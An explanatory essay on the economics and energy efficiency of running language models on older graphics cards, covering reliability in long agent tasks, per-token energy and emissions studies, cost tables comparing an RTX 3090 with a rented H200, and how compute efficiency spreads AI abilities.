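Small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. Suppose a task has 200 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete 82% of such tasks, but one that gets 99% right would complete only 13%. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so the gap is usually smaller. Still, a model a few points behind on short questions can be much further behind on long tasks. According to Hermes, the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still leads the new Qwen4 model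 on demanding programming tests.

Old cards have become useful for agents. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) recalls that no model he could run at home worked in the coding agent Claude Code until GLM-4.5 appeared in July 2025. Even the smaller version of GLM-4.5 needed at least four RTX 3090s, but one can now run a more capable model. Osman once used the same type of card for Llama 2, whose context was limited to about 4,000 tokens.

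Osman expects a model equivalent to GLM-5.2 to run on one 32 GB card by late 2027. He bases this on the Densing Law, by which the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every 3.5 months. Going from 744 billion parameters to 40 billion takes 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months. The forecast assumes the trend holds for every ability that matters, but it probably won't hold for obscure facts, which small models have hardly become better at storing. Osman founded a company that promotes locally run AI and owns many of these cards, so he has an interest in the forecast.

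### Energy per token

In *GreenLLM*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the energy use of the T4, V100 and A100 running Llama models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each request had 160 input tokens and 140 output tokens, typical lengths for conversations with ChatGPT. The older cards tended to use less energy per token than the A100 with the two smaller models. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they used less energy per token only when requests arrived slowly.

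A large card draws a lot of power even when it has little to do. Until the card is fully busy, adding requests increases its token output faster than its power draw. The A100 has more capacity to fill, so it gains more from a heavy load.

Dividing a card's maximum power by its memory bandwidth gives a rough estimate of the hardware's own efficiency in single-user decode. The result is about 0.22 joules per gigabyte for the T4, 0.26 for the A100 and 0.33 for the V100. The T4 does well because its power limit is only 70 watts. The V100 is the least efficient of the three by this measure, so its good results with small models are probably because those models underuse the A100.

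One-billion-parameter models were of limited use in 2024, but the result may matter more now. At four bits, Qwen4-35B-A3B reads about 2 GB of weights per token, as much as a one-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. An old card with enough memory might therefore run it efficiently for one user. The comparison does not hold for several users, because their requests use different experts.

*Towards Sustainable Large Language Model Serving* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the T4 with the RTX 6000 Ada, a 2023 workstation card with a 300-watt power limit. It tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 64. With one request at a time, the T4 used 28% less energy than the newer card for the 1-billion-parameter model and 20% less for the 7-billion-parameter model, but 1.4 times as much for the 3-billion-parameter model. With larger batches, the T4 used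 up to 2.9 times as much energy, and the 7-billion-parameter model soon exceeded its memory.

The odd result for the middle model is a reason for caution. Together with the measured times, it implies that the newer card drew about as much power as the T4 in that test, but almost three times as much with the largest model. The speeds are also suspicious, because the T4 was only 9.5% slower in single-user decode with the smallest model, although the newer card has about three times its bandwidth. The newer card must have spent much of its time waiting for software. Better software would make it faster and could reduce or reverse the T4's lead.

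Old and new cards can also share the work. Shi and colleagues tried running prefill on an A100 and decode on a T4 or V100. This needed a connection of more than 10 gigabits per second even at one request per second, because the KV cache moves between the cards. They also tried speculative decoding with the small draft model on the old card and the main model on the new one, which sends only the drafted tokens and their probabilities over the network. Choosing between such arrangements cut carbon emissions by up to 40.6% compared with using the A100 alone, and more than 90% of requests still met their time limits.

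### Emissions from making a card and from using it

Both studies count the emissions from manufacturing a card as well as from its electricity:

emissions per request = energy × carbon intensity of the grid + (running time ÷ card's lifetime) × emissions from manufacture

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that manufacturing emitted 10.3 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent for a T4 and 26.6 kg for an RTX 6000 Ada. They assume a five-year lifetime. The table shows the largest share of total emissions that came from manufacturing on each of three electricity grids.

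| Grid | Grams per kWh | T4 | RTX 6000 Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Québec (hydro and wind) | 31 | 19.7% | 30.7% |
| California (gas and solar) | 262 | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| Utah, Wyoming and neighbours (coal and gas) | 647 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

On all three grids, most emissions come from electricity. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that old cards suit regions with clean power and new cards suit regions with dirty power. Keeping a card longer also spreads the emissions from its manufacture over more requests.

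For someone who already owns a T4, however, only a replacement would cause new manufacturing emissions. A new RTX 6000 Ada would have to save about 860 kWh in Québec to offset the emissions from its manufacture, but only about 100 kWh in California and 41 kWh on the coal-heavy grid. A busy server could save 100 kWh within weeks, while a card that one person uses occasionally might never save that much. The estimates of manufacturing emissions cover only the chip and its memory, so the true thresholds are probably higher.

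### The cost of a million tokens

The cost of generating text depends on the price of the card, the electricity and the number of tokens it produces:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 0.0036)

Osman reports that used RTX 3090s now sell for more than their launch price of about $1,500. The table uses the launch price as a low estimate, spread over three years with no resale value. The assumed electricity price is $0.15 per kWh, with the card drawing its full 350 watts, and the assumed rent for an H200 is $3 an hour. All rows are for Qwen4-35B-A3B. The H200 speeds come from oaoage. The RTX 3090 speeds are estimates, based on the AMD card's speed for one request and on oMLX's 2.9-fold gain for four.

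| Card and use | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Cost per hour | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 already owned, electricity only | 1 | 100 | $0.05 | $0.15 |
| RTX 3090 already owned, electricity only | 4 | 290 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| RTX 3090 bought for $1,500, busy 8 hours a day | 1 | 100 | $0.22 | $0.62 |
| RTX 3090 bought for $1,500, busy 8 hours a day | 4 | 290 | $0.22 | $0.21 |
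| RTX 3090 bought for $1,500, busy 1 hour a day | 1 | 100 | $1.42 | $3.95 |
| Rented H200 | 1 | 330 | $3.00 | $2.53 |
| Rented H200 | 64 | 2,660 | $3.00 | $0.31 |

Batching 64 requests cuts the H200's cost per token eightfold. With one request at a time, the H200 costs much more per token than a busy older card. With 64, it costs half as much as a purchased RTX 3090 serving one person, and slightly more than one serving four. This ranking is sensitive to the H200's rental price, since each extra dollar an hour adds $0.84 per million tokens with one request and $0.10 with 64.

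The cost per token depends as much on how much someone uses the card as on which card it is. A person who buys an RTX 3090 and generates text for one hour a day pays more per token than someone who rents the H200 for that hour. The electricity-only rows apply to someone who would keep the card anyway, for example to play games. Anyone else gives up the money they could get by selling it. The table also leaves out the host computer, which might add 100 watts.

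The old card compares less well on energy. At full power, the RTX 3090 uses about 3.5 joules per token for one user. An H200 at its 700-watt limit uses about 2.1 joules per token for one request and 0.26 when serving 64 at once. A busy H200 therefore uses less than a tenth of the energy per token that the RTX 3090 uses for one user, though the old card may still be cheaper for its owner.

An old card can also be very efficient when it serves a small model to many users. At the speed Han and Qu measured for the four-bit Llama 3.1 8B with 64 users, an RTX A5000 running at its 230-watt limit would generate a million tokens for less than half a cent of electricity.

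The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of card. Hermes cites $0.55 per task for Qwen4-35B-A3B and $3.53 for Qwen3.8-27B, a 6.4-fold difference between two models that fit on the same 24 GB card. These are costs for hosted models, so the ratio may differ for someone running them on their own card.

### Access for small users, performance for large ones

Cheaper computation helps large companies as well as people with old cards. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model of training:

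performance = A(H(investment))

H is the number of computing operations that a given amount of money buys, and it rises as hardware improves. A is the performance that a given number of operations yields, and it rises as algorithms improve. As both rise, it takes less investment to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment yields more performance, which they call the performance effect.

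The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the companies that spend most use the same improvements to reach new abilities first, and they have advanced further by the time others catch up. The GPQA-Diamond scores above show both effects. The best score on a 24 GB card rose 53 points, while the best score among closed models rose 52.

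Pilz and colleagues describe conditions that would change this picture. Small users eventually catch up on tasks with a performance ceiling, as they did with reading handwritten digits. The leaders' advantage grows if they spend more or keep their algorithms secret. In direct competition, such as trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot. The researchers expect dangerous abilities, like other abilities, to appear first in the largest models and spread later, which would give governments and developers time to prepare defences.

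### How far the model applies to inference

Pilz and colleagues initially assume that people can use only models they have trained themselves. Owners of old cards almost never train models, so their access depends on whether developers release the weights. When developers do, abilities spread much faster than this assumption predicts, because users pay nothing for training. If developers stopped releasing weights, better inference software would not give old cards abilities beyond those of the models already released.

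A developer with less computing power can still train a model by taking longer, but for inference, a model that doesn't fit in a card's memory is barely usable until someone makes it smaller. Older cards also benefit less from efficiency improvements, since new kernels and number formats often don't support them.

The performance effect applies more directly. Someone with many new chips can run larger models, let them reason for longer and run thousands of copies at once. Pilz and colleagues point out that large companies could use more or faster copies of a model for defence even after others had models of equal ability.

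This suggests that rules restricting the sale of new chips, such as US export controls, can delay access to a given ability but not prevent it for long. If algorithms make inference three times as efficient each year, then for a fixed level of ability, those gains would make up for the V100's lower bandwidth relative to the H100 in 14 months and its slower arithmetic in 23. At 1.5 times a year, near the bottom of the plausible range, this would take three to five years. Both estimates assume that the improvements work on the V100 and that the new models fit in its memory.

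Such rules restrict large-scale use more than small-scale use. A group with only old cards can run a capable model for a few users, but it needs many more cards and much more electricity to serve millions of people or run large numbers of agents. Training a leading model is harder still. Many of the best small open models come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, so limits on their chips could also slow the supply of new models for old cards everywhere, though distillation from stronger models reduces this slowdown.
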